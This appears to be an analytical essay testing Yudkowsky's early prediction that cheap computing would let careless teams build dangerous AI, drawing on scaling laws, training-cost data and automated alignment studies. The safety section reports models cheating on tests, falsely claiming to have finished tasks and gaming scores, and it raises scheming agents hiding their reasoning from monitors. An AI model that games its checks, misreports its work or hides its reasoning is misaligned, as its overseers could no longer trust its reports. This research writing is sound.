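# The early prediction that cheap computing would let careless, poorly funded actors build dangerous AI, and how it compares with what happened

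## What was predicted in 2001 and 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), helped to found the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2001, and again in a book chapter of 2008, he argued that every gain in computing power reduces how much people need to understand to build a powerful AI, but does not help them make it safe. If he was right, people with less and less understanding would become able to build dangerous AI simply as time passed. Many readers also concluded that the danger would come from small, careless teams with little money.

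The most capable systems have come from a few companies that spend billions of dollars, which makes the prediction look wrong. It looks right if one considers older capabilities, which released models and falling prices have made available to almost anyone who wants them. People also disagree partly because they have different predictions in mind, and what Yudkowsky wrote is narrower than the version in circulation.

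### Terms

Today's AI systems are usually models, which are very large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or an action. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, so it stops being one when better models appear, even if it is as capable as before.

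How fast a capability gets cheaper depends largely on how fast hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency improve. Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation one dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Yudkowsky's argument is about hardware progress, which he often calls Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

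Someone who wants a capability can build a model by training it from scratch, alter a model that somebody else has released, or use an existing model as it is. Altering is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gets part of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. When Yudkowsky wrote about falling barriers, he had building in mind. He did not separate it from the other routes, and much of the later confusion comes from that.

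"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he defined Friendliness as the actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent rather than malevolent. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) defined Friendly AI more technically as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself. The capital F marks a technical goal rather than good manners.

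### The falling line of 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* is a book-length document that spends about two pages, near the end, on the argument about computing power. Yudkowsky starts from the hardware of March 2001, when a single chip performed around a billion operations per second and that figure was doubling every couple of years. He says nobody knows how much computing power an AI needs, and that it probably depends on how smart the researchers are. Conversely, he argues, how smart the researchers need to be depends on how much computing power they have.

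Yudkowsky pictures a graph with researcher intelligence on the vertical axis. A line marking the intelligence needed to create AI starts far above any human level and sinks slowly as computers improve. The best AI projects of the day form a row of peaks below it. At some point the line touches the tallest peak, and that project creates AI. Futurists of the time tended instead to draw computing power as a rising curve and the power of a human brain as a flat line, with AI arriving where the two cross.

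Yudkowsky also considers a second level, the intelligence needed to make an AI Friendly, and sees no obvious reason for it to fall. He argues that once somebody has solved the problem of building AI, Friendliness depends on architecture, content and depth of understanding, which faster machines do not supply. In 2001 he thought that building an AI still took more intelligence than making it Friendly. Anyone able to make an AI run on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop processor of the period, would in his view be "vastly smarter" than he was, and he hoped they would also know far more about Friendliness.

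Much then depends on when the falling level of ability needed to create AI first comes within a project's reach. If that happens while creating AI still takes more ability than making it Friendly, the winning team will be able to do both. If the level has already dropped below what Friendliness requires, some projects will be able to create AI but not make it safe, and the range of such projects will widen every year. Yudkowsky hoped for the first case and said outright that the second would come eventually.

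He lists five factors that govern the outcome. The first four are the intelligence required to create AI, which falls as computing power grows; to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which stays constant; to apply such a theory; and to accept that Friendliness is necessary. The fifth is how much differences in intelligence, compared with differences in funding and luck, affect how fast a project advances. The fourth factor gets one line in the text and deserves more, because a very talented team can still not believe that there is a problem.

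The remark about funding also allows for what later happened. Yudkowsky writes that once building AI is easier than making it Friendly, humanity will be "safer, though not safe" if smarter researchers still move faster than others. If researcher intelligence matters little compared with differences in funding, safety will depend on how widely the AI community has accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. He does not say which of these cases he expects.

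With vast computing power, Yudkowsky wrote, creating AI may no longer require an AI researcher, and "any good hacker" may be able to do it. With "supersaturated" computing power (a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful), somebody might create AI by accident. Directed evolution, in which programmers breed and select programs without designing them, then works at least as well as intelligent design. Friendliness is somewhat harder to achieve that way, so it becomes the largest part of a careful project's work, and a project that skimped on it would finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive competition among ten first-rank projects, but not among a hundred.

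Yudkowsky's picture simplifies by showing a single line for all projects, as though they all had the same computers. By his own reasoning, a project with a thousand times the hardware of its rivals should need less understanding than they do, so at any given time the richest projects should need the least. Cheap computing would then let poor teams do what rich teams could have done some years earlier with equally little understanding.

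Yudkowsky has written on his website that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the 2001 text. The text is still good evidence of what he predicted in 2001, but it would be unfair to treat each line of it as his settled view.

### The chapter of 2008

Yudkowsky wrote the second version in 2006. It was published in 2008 as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The website that disowns the early work recommends this chapter as a statement of his more recent views, so the chapter should count for more where the two texts differ.

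Its section on hardware opens with the popular assumption that large computers are what makes AI possible, which Yudkowsky calls extremely questionable. He thinks people talk about hardware because they can chart its progress, whereas nobody can chart progress in understanding intelligence. Instead of a minimum amount of hardware, he proposes a minimum level of researcher understanding needed to build AI, which decreases as hardware improves. He does not provide enough detail to turn this into a formal relation between computing power and knowledge. His limiting case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of brute-force search and no understanding.

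More computing power makes it easier to build AI by brute force or by combining techniques that work although nobody understands them well, but neither approach helps with Friendliness. Yudkowsky considers it acceptable to succeed at both AI and Friendly AI, or to fail at both. The unacceptable outcome is to succeed at AI while failing at Friendly AI, and Moore's Law makes that outcome easier to reach.

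Later in the chapter, while discussing whether nanotechnology should come before or after AI, Yudkowsky (2008) condenses this argument into a joke that he calls "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the lowest IQ that would let somebody destroy the world falls by one point every year and a half. Fifteen IQ points make one standard deviation, so the requirement would fall by a full standard deviation in twenty-two and a half years. The rate is not a measurement, since Yudkowsky gives no starting value or data, and a few pages earlier he asks the reader to excuse his use of IQ as a metaphor. The joke is about destroying the world, while the argument is about building AI, which is probably one reason people also quote the joke about viruses and bombs.

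Yudkowsky's two statements about safety differ slightly in strength. In the hardware section he says that he sees no obvious reason why more computing power would help with Friendliness, but just before the joke he says that it does not help at all.

In the hardware section, Yudkowsky also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can hope to control plutonium and enriched uranium because these are scarce and the plants that make them are large. Computers are everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. He writes that "only" missing knowledge separates humanity from the risky regime, rather than a large, visible installation such as a bank of isotope centrifuges. In an analogy he admits may be over-dramatic, he imagines cars and ships all over the world running on subcritical masses of enriched uranium before any physicist has thought of the chain reaction.

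Yudkowsky put little trust in controls on supercomputers. Regulators might well control a few ultra-expensive machines, but "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would not argue for such controls, but he would not spend much effort fighting them either, because he did not expect the "good guys" to need the supercomputers of their day. He imagined that careful builders would succeed through understanding, while less careful ones would rely on heavy computation.

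### A modest and a strong reading

These predictions can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that growing computing power lets people build dangerous AI with less understanding than they would once have needed. The strong reading adds that the builders will be small, poorly funded and careless groups, and that the first dangerous system will come from an obscure one.

The chapter supports the modest reading and in places contradicts the strong one. Having said that Moore's Law makes the bad outcome easier, Yudkowsky adds that it is thankfully not easy, and that he doubts AI will be easy when somebody finally builds it. His reason is competition. Some parties will exert "tremendous effort", and one of them will succeed soon after tremendous effort first becomes enough. Whoever waits until the task is cheap arrives second. The examples elsewhere in the chapter fit this. Yudkowsky imagines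 a promising prototype that attracts another $100 million in venture capital and buys a thousand times as much supercomputing power, though he doubts that the money would buy anything like a thousandfold gain in intelligence. (How far a single project could pull ahead of everyone else was the subject of his dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, which appeared in book form as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).)

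His argument also doesn't require the builders to be foolish or malicious. In a passage about communist revolutionaries, he warns that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, nor even unusually stupid". Near the end, he describes a nightmare in which the field has a catalogue of mature, powerful, publicly available techniques that can be combined to build an unfriendly AI but not a Friendly one. A large budget would not solve this problem, because it lies in the techniques the builders inherited.

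Yudkowsky did make the strong version of the prediction in 2001, in reply to a proposal that humanity relinquish AI altogether. He argued that if law-abiding countries stopped, Moore's Law would still continue. AI would come within reach first of countries that refused to stop, then of smaller groups that refused, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement", until it could eventually arise by pure accident. In a neighbouring passage, he argued that outlawing AI research, or merely making it disreputable, would make the most advanced project more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cares less about Friendliness.

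These forecasts are conditional on the serious players leaving the field, which did not happen. Yudkowsky expects nearly the opposite for an open field in the same text. He argues against regulation by saying that the most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers, who are the most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI. Anyone who faults him for the basement hacker prediction should also fault him for this one, because it is the one that applies to what happened.

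The 2008 chapter comes closest to describing a careless, poorly funded AI builder in a story about nanocomputers, which are hypothetical, enormously powerful machines built at molecular scale. In the story, a responsible international consortium develops nanotechnology and averts its physical dangers, but the computers spread anyway, and "someone" then uses brute force to create an unfriendly AI. The story gives no details about who this is or how much money they have. The scenario also requires computers far more powerful than any that exist now.

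Well-funded actors can be careless too. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues mention the danger of an arms race "won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". A rich laboratory can cut corners to win such a race, and it has more resources than a poor one. In the same paper, they treat AI as mainly a software problem that will need new insight and won't be solved by Moore's Law alone.

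### The wider fear

The proposal to relinquish AI came from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that twentieth-century weapons had required rare raw materials, protected information or large-scale activity, but that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge. Accidents and abuses would for the first time be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would amplify it, because a replicating machine or organism can multiply, whereas a bomb goes off only once. His point that these technologies would not need large factories resembles Yudkowsky's point that AI does not need centrifuges. But Joy mainly feared "extreme individuals" who want to do harm, while Yudkowsky's main concern was well-meaning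 builders who do not understand what they have made.

Nielsen (2024) continues the general worry in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, asking whether science is "democratizing Armageddon". He defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive procedure that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today and thinks science will probably find some. This extends the strong reading beyond AI. Nielsen's definition specifies an ordinary budget, whereas Yudkowsky's line on a chart referred to brains. In Nielsen's account, AI might itself be a danger, or it might speed up the discovery of other recipes, in which case the person who follows the recipe need not build any AI.

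### Four claims

The early prediction is easier to judge in pieces, because the pieces can come apart. One can be true while its neighbour is false.

The core of both texts is the *substitution claim*, which is that more computing power reduces the understanding people need to build powerful AI. If the claim is right, builders with more computation will reach capabilities that they could not have designed and cannot fully explain. The claim would be weaker if AI had advanced only after someone developed a theory of intelligence, and extra hardware had made little difference before then.

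The *asymmetry claim* is that more computing power does not make it easier to build safe AI. A single safety technique that clearly improves with computation is enough to refute the claim as stated. The version worth testing is that computation helps safety less than it helps capability. If safety methods keep pace with capability as models grow, the gap between them that worried Yudkowsky does not open.

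The *cheap-entry claim* is that building dangerous AI will come within reach of ordinary budgets, with no large installation needed. Yudkowsky still held the underlying idea years after the chapter. In the interview that Horgan published as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that he could not see any reasonable law delaying AI for very long on a planet where computers are "already ubiquitous". Testing the claim requires fixing a level of capability first, because the price of matching a given older model can fall every year while the price of building the best current one rises. A falling threshold describes only the first price. The test also requires a definition of how much capability counts as dangerous, which neither text gives in measurable terms.

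The last claim, the *careless-builder claim*, is that the builders of dangerous AI will tend to be those with the least insight and caution. Yudkowsky argued that this would hold under a ban or with supersaturated computing power, but not in an open field with scarce computing power. The test is to compare the precautions of the developers who first reached each dangerous capability with those of developers who came later or had less money. Insight and caution should be judged separately, because a team can have one without the other.

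## How computing power replaces understanding

The substitution claim and the asymmetry claim are both about how far computation can replace knowledge. A small model, which is only an illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky's texts, helps distinguish them.

Suppose a project has understanding *u* and a budget of *B* dollars, and each dollar buys *p* units of computation. The project can then afford *B × p* units. It succeeds in building a powerful AI when

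*u ≥ U(B × p)*

where *U* is the least understanding that is enough with that much computation. The substitution claim is that *U* falls as *B × p* grows.

Yudkowsky based his argument on changes in *p* and treated money separately, as something that affects how fast a project advances. But *U* depends on the product of *p* and the budget, so multiplying the budget by a thousand lowers *U* as much as a thousandfold fall in the price of computation. Developers' budgets have grown enormously, so both factors have pushed *U* down.

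Another threshold, *F*, is the understanding needed to make the AI safe, which Yudkowsky treated as constant. He worried about projects whose understanding lies between *U* and *F*. If computation also lowers *F*, the gap between the two widens only if *U* falls faster.

### From natural selection to gradient training

Computing power can replace understanding when there is a way to produce candidate solutions and to score them. Repeating those two steps often enough can find a solution that nobody could have designed, and nobody has to know why it works.

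Yudkowsky's limiting case is natural selection, which uses no understanding at all. Mutations produce variants, and the variants that reproduce more become more common. The process is very slow because each trial takes a whole lifetime and mutations are not guided by what went wrong in the previous generation.

A chess program can do without most of what a grandmaster knows about strategy if it looks far enough ahead. It considers its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies and so on, scores the positions at the end of each line, and picks the move that does best against good play. Programmers still have to supply the rules and a rough method of scoring positions. The computer scientist Rich Sutton recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that massive, deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers,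 who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

Developers build today's language models through gradient training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats the process on more text. This is far more efficient than mutation because a single error yields a correction for every parameter. Developers choose the general form of the network, the training text and the loss. They don't write any rules of grammar or chemistry, and they don't need to know how the finished network represents either.

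People contribute less and less knowledge of the solution from chess search to gradient training, but they still have to provide the score. That will matter for safety, where a good score is hard to find.

Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as though the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to make progress. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available, and general methods overtake those built on human knowledge. This is close to the substitution claim, and Sutton also credits *p*. However, measurements are needed to determine how much computation it takes to replace a given amount of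 knowledge, because historical cases can't show this.

### What ten times the computation buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded how the loss on unseen text changed. When they divided the computation sensibly between a larger model and more training, the loss followed a power law:

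*L = (C₀ / C)^0.050*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *C₀* is a constant. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly puts the gain from doubling the model or the data at a few percent. These gains were small but dependable. Kaplan and colleagues found that the relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, although they noted that the curve has to flatten eventually.

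They also found that some design decisions hardly mattered. When they varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of forty and kept the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed only slightly. The loss of a network with six very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with forty-eight narrower layers, so someone who didn't know which shape was better could have guessed and got nearly the same result.

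Other decisions mattered a lot, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach and built ever larger models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their fitted formula was

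*L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove.

They tested the conclusion on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With the same computing budget they trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. (One shouldn't lean on the second decimal of the predicted losses. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-examined the fitted constants and their confidence intervals.)

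The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of step sizes for every model. Training programs take smaller steps towards the end of a run, so a run measured partway through looked worse than one planned to stop at that point. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less text look less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. Having a great deal of computing power did not prevent some of the world's best-equipped laboratories from then using it badly. But computing power also provided the missing knowledge, since Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the mistake by running hundreds of experiments.

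Neither formula explains why the loss falls as it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ from one regime to another. Developers can use such a law to plan a training run without a theory of why it holds, just as an engineer can use a table of measured strengths without a theory of the material.

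### How much is computation and how much is method

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure how much developers' own methods contribute to a model's performance. They collected data on the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and on the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same kind of exam. They used a regression to split each score into parts due to computation, progress shared by all developers, and the particular developer, with a remainder specific to the model.

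Ten times the computation raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79. For a model that scores 50% after correction for guessing, that means a rise to about 69%. An 11% reduction in loss, which sounds negligible, can therefore correspond to a gain of nineteen points on an exam.

The regression also estimates how much extra computation would substitute for better methods. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much computation. Microsoft's methods made its computation about sixty times as effective as that of small developers, while the figure for the Chinese developer DeepSeek was only 2.3. So a small developer that knew none of Microsoft's methods could in principle have matched its scores by using about sixty times as much computation as Microsoft. However, some of what the regression counts as method is really other people's computation, because the category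 includes distillation from stronger models.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that computation accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in the earliest part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the latest part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much training computation and scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The researchers attribute a rise of 2.9 to computation alone, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer's methods. These add up to more than the actual rise because GPT-4.5 used its computation relatively inefficiently. Across all 809 models, computation explains only 32% of the differences in performance, since smaller developers vary widely in how well they use it.

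The compute figures for some large proprietary models are outside estimates, although scale remained the dominant factor when the researchers left those models out. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which use a lot of extra computation while answering. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had set aside, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though training compute was still the largest factor. A more basic problem here is that the regression assumes better methods work like extra computation. It can estimate how much computation would match a better method, but it can't show whether some capabilities need an idea that no amount of computation would replace.

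### Which understanding became unnecessary

So far, "understanding" has meant two things with quite different histories. One is a theory of how the system thinks, which would let someone predict and explain its behaviour from what goes on inside it. The other is engineering skill, which includes choosing training data, setting step sizes and keeping a very large run going.

Developers say they lack a good theory of what happens inside their models. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledged this in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), and the way developers check their models still reflects it. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a research summary from August 2026, Anthropic calls it enormously challenging to measure whether alignment research succeeds. (Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend.)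 The company relies on tests of behaviour, including Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. Developers would have less need for such tests if they had a good theory of the model's inner workings.

Training a large model still takes engineering skill. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to get the settings right beforehand by extrapolating from small experiments. Even skilled companies don't fully control the outcome. Mertens and colleagues found that, for the same developer, period and amount of computation, a model at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Possible reasons they mention include experimentation, specialisation and general uncertainty about how training will turn out.

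In 2008 Yudkowsky used "understanding" mainly to mean a theory of intelligence. He contrasted it with brute force and with techniques that work although nobody knows why, and gradient training on a huge scale fits that description well. In this sense, the claim that computing power can replace understanding has held up. The 2001 version, which is about how intelligent the researchers must be, has held up less well. Cheap computation was supposed to let any good hacker build AI, but at the frontier more computation has come with harder engineering. The model above would need two kinds of *u* to capture this, one that computation makes less necessary and one that very large runs make more necessary. A large budget helps with both, since it pays for the machines and for people who know how to use them.

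Computing power has also replaced understanding to a greater extent than Yudkowsky seems to have expected. In 2010, he and his colleagues still thought new insights were necessary. Some have come, such as the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, but they were mostly about how to train networks efficiently, and builders learned little from them about how a mind works.

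### Whether computation can also buy safety

Yudkowsky expected safety to take little labour. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he guessed that even a reckless project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He based his case for the asymmetry on depth of understanding rather than labour.

Gradient training suggests a better argument for the asymmetry. Computation replaces understanding where there is a score to optimise, and capability is fairly easy to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment is harder to score. Researchers want to know whether a system will act against its developers' intentions once deployed, but they can't safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge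 what the results imply for the system itself. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.

Handing the research to AI agents might then make matters worse, even if the agents don't intend to sabotage it. If developers train them to produce work that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake across hundreds of studies, which together would inspire much more confidence than they should. In physics, later experiments usually expose this sort of mistake, but in alignment it might not be discovered until a dangerous system is deployed.

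The argument concerns a research programme that mostly doesn't exist yet, but Bowkis and colleagues cite some early signs. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of cases. Researchers at Anthropic have also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A team presumably uses more computation than one agent, so in this case extra computation seems to have improved capability but reduced safety.

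There is now direct evidence, however, that computation can do safety work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. In the accompanying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. A month earlier, Zhang, Sleight and Benton had described in *A3* an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes.

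The most thorough test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring program approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single high-end chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests and returned the score, and the agent tried again.

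The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also barred the agents from using test data and from distilling a stronger model, because distillation would have passed on that model's good behaviour without any new method.

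According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. In all ten cases the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

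The contest favored the agents. The humans couldn't see their results and improve their methods, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. On deception, the agents averaged 85% and the humans 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues accordingly don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

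In a further experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about sixty hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This case matters most for the future because a new, more capable system will need safety work that only weaker systems can provide. But the two models were very close in capability (156 and 158 on a common index), and Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

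These results are enough to reject the claim that computation doesn't help with safety at all. For failures that people can already measure, *F* falls when computation gets cheaper. Whether it falls as fast as *U* is much less clear, and the study gives reasons to doubt it. People chose and validated the tests, and when the agents optimised against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Describing the failure well therefore still depended on human understanding. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was also later softened. Chen and colleagues also expect that some harder failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

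They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky and colleagues defined it, has to stay benevolent while it improves itself, which is a much harder condition to meet. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is optimistic about how much testing of oversight methods automated researchers could do, but its analysis changes if those researchers might be scheming. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning catches cheating only if the agent doesn't hide it.

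The low price weakens one version of the early prediction. A small team that alters an open-weight model could afford half-hour training runs and an agent at $4 an hour, so lack of money alone need not keep it from doing this kind of safety work. The team would still have to believe the work was necessary, which Yudkowsky rightly listed as a separate condition in 2001.

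## Why the most capable systems became so expensive

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, as Yudkowsky expected. But the best systems at any given date have become more expensive, because developers used the savings to buy more computation and raised their budgets as well.

Developers spent more on computation because it kept producing better models. Suppose a developer's model scores 50% on the kind of exam that Mertens and colleagues studied. If the developer's budget stays constant and chips do 49% more work per dollar each year, it can use 3.3 times as much computation after three years. By their regression, that would raise the score to about 60%. A rival that increased its computation fivefold each year would reach about 84%, so a developer that only waited for cheaper chips would fall behind.

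Those two rates are the current estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the non-profit research institute updated in November 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year since 2023. The cost of a run is the amount of computation divided by the amount each dollar buys, so its yearly growth is

*5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4*

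The two periods differ, but Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, which is close. Chips would have to do five times as much work per dollar every year to keep the cost of a leading run constant. At the actual rates, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $30 million in three years, while the leading run at that time would cost about $3.8 billion.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in computation since 2010 to higher spending, and less of it to better hardware. Developers link more chips together and run them for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects them to stop being worth extending at around nine months, a limit that frontier developers may reach in about 2027. After that, they will need even more chips to keep computation growing at the same rate.

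Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the high cost of the most capable systems as a case of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more things. Computation has likewise become cheaper, but its use has grown faster than its price has fallen.

### What one training run costs

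*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful public estimates. It covers 41 models that were among the ten most computation-heavy when they came out. Because a chip is still useful after a training run but loses about 28% of its value in a year, the estimates count only the value the chips lost during each run, plus the cost of energy. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, the most of any model announced by then, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

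Training costs had grown by an estimated 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, quotes this rate alongside the 3.5× figure, making clear that the latter is higher because it covers a later period.

The highest published cost estimate has since risen more slowly than either rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive training run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4× a year would have brought the cost to about eighteen times GPT-4's by July 2026, and growth of 3.5× to about sixty-five times. But the chart covers only models that Epoch AI has cost estimates for, and it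 may miss the most expensive ones.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation into money with the formula

*cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. For an Nvidia H100 chip, peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. With 35% utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour, Grok 4 would have taken 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million. Estimates from rental prices came out about twice as high on average as those that Cottier and colleagues based on lost value, so the comparable figure is about $400 million. That is ten times GPT-4's cost.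 The result depends heavily on utilisation, which tends to be lower in the later stages of training.

### What the cost of the final run leaves out

All these figures cover only the final training run. Developers first run smaller-scale experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of developers' research computing goes into final runs. They relied on an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and on documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

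| Developer and period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

Reaching the frontier therefore costs between four and ten times as much as the final run. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a smaller multiple, between 1.2 and 4, but they were estimating the computation behind one model rather than a company's whole research programme.

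A company that follows the leaders might avoid some of this cost, since it can read their publications, train on their models' outputs, or concentrate on something it knows is possible. If so, it should spend relatively more on final runs and less on exploration. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the matter. Both followers still spent well over $100 million a year on research computing, which is a large budget even though it is a few percent of OpenAI's.

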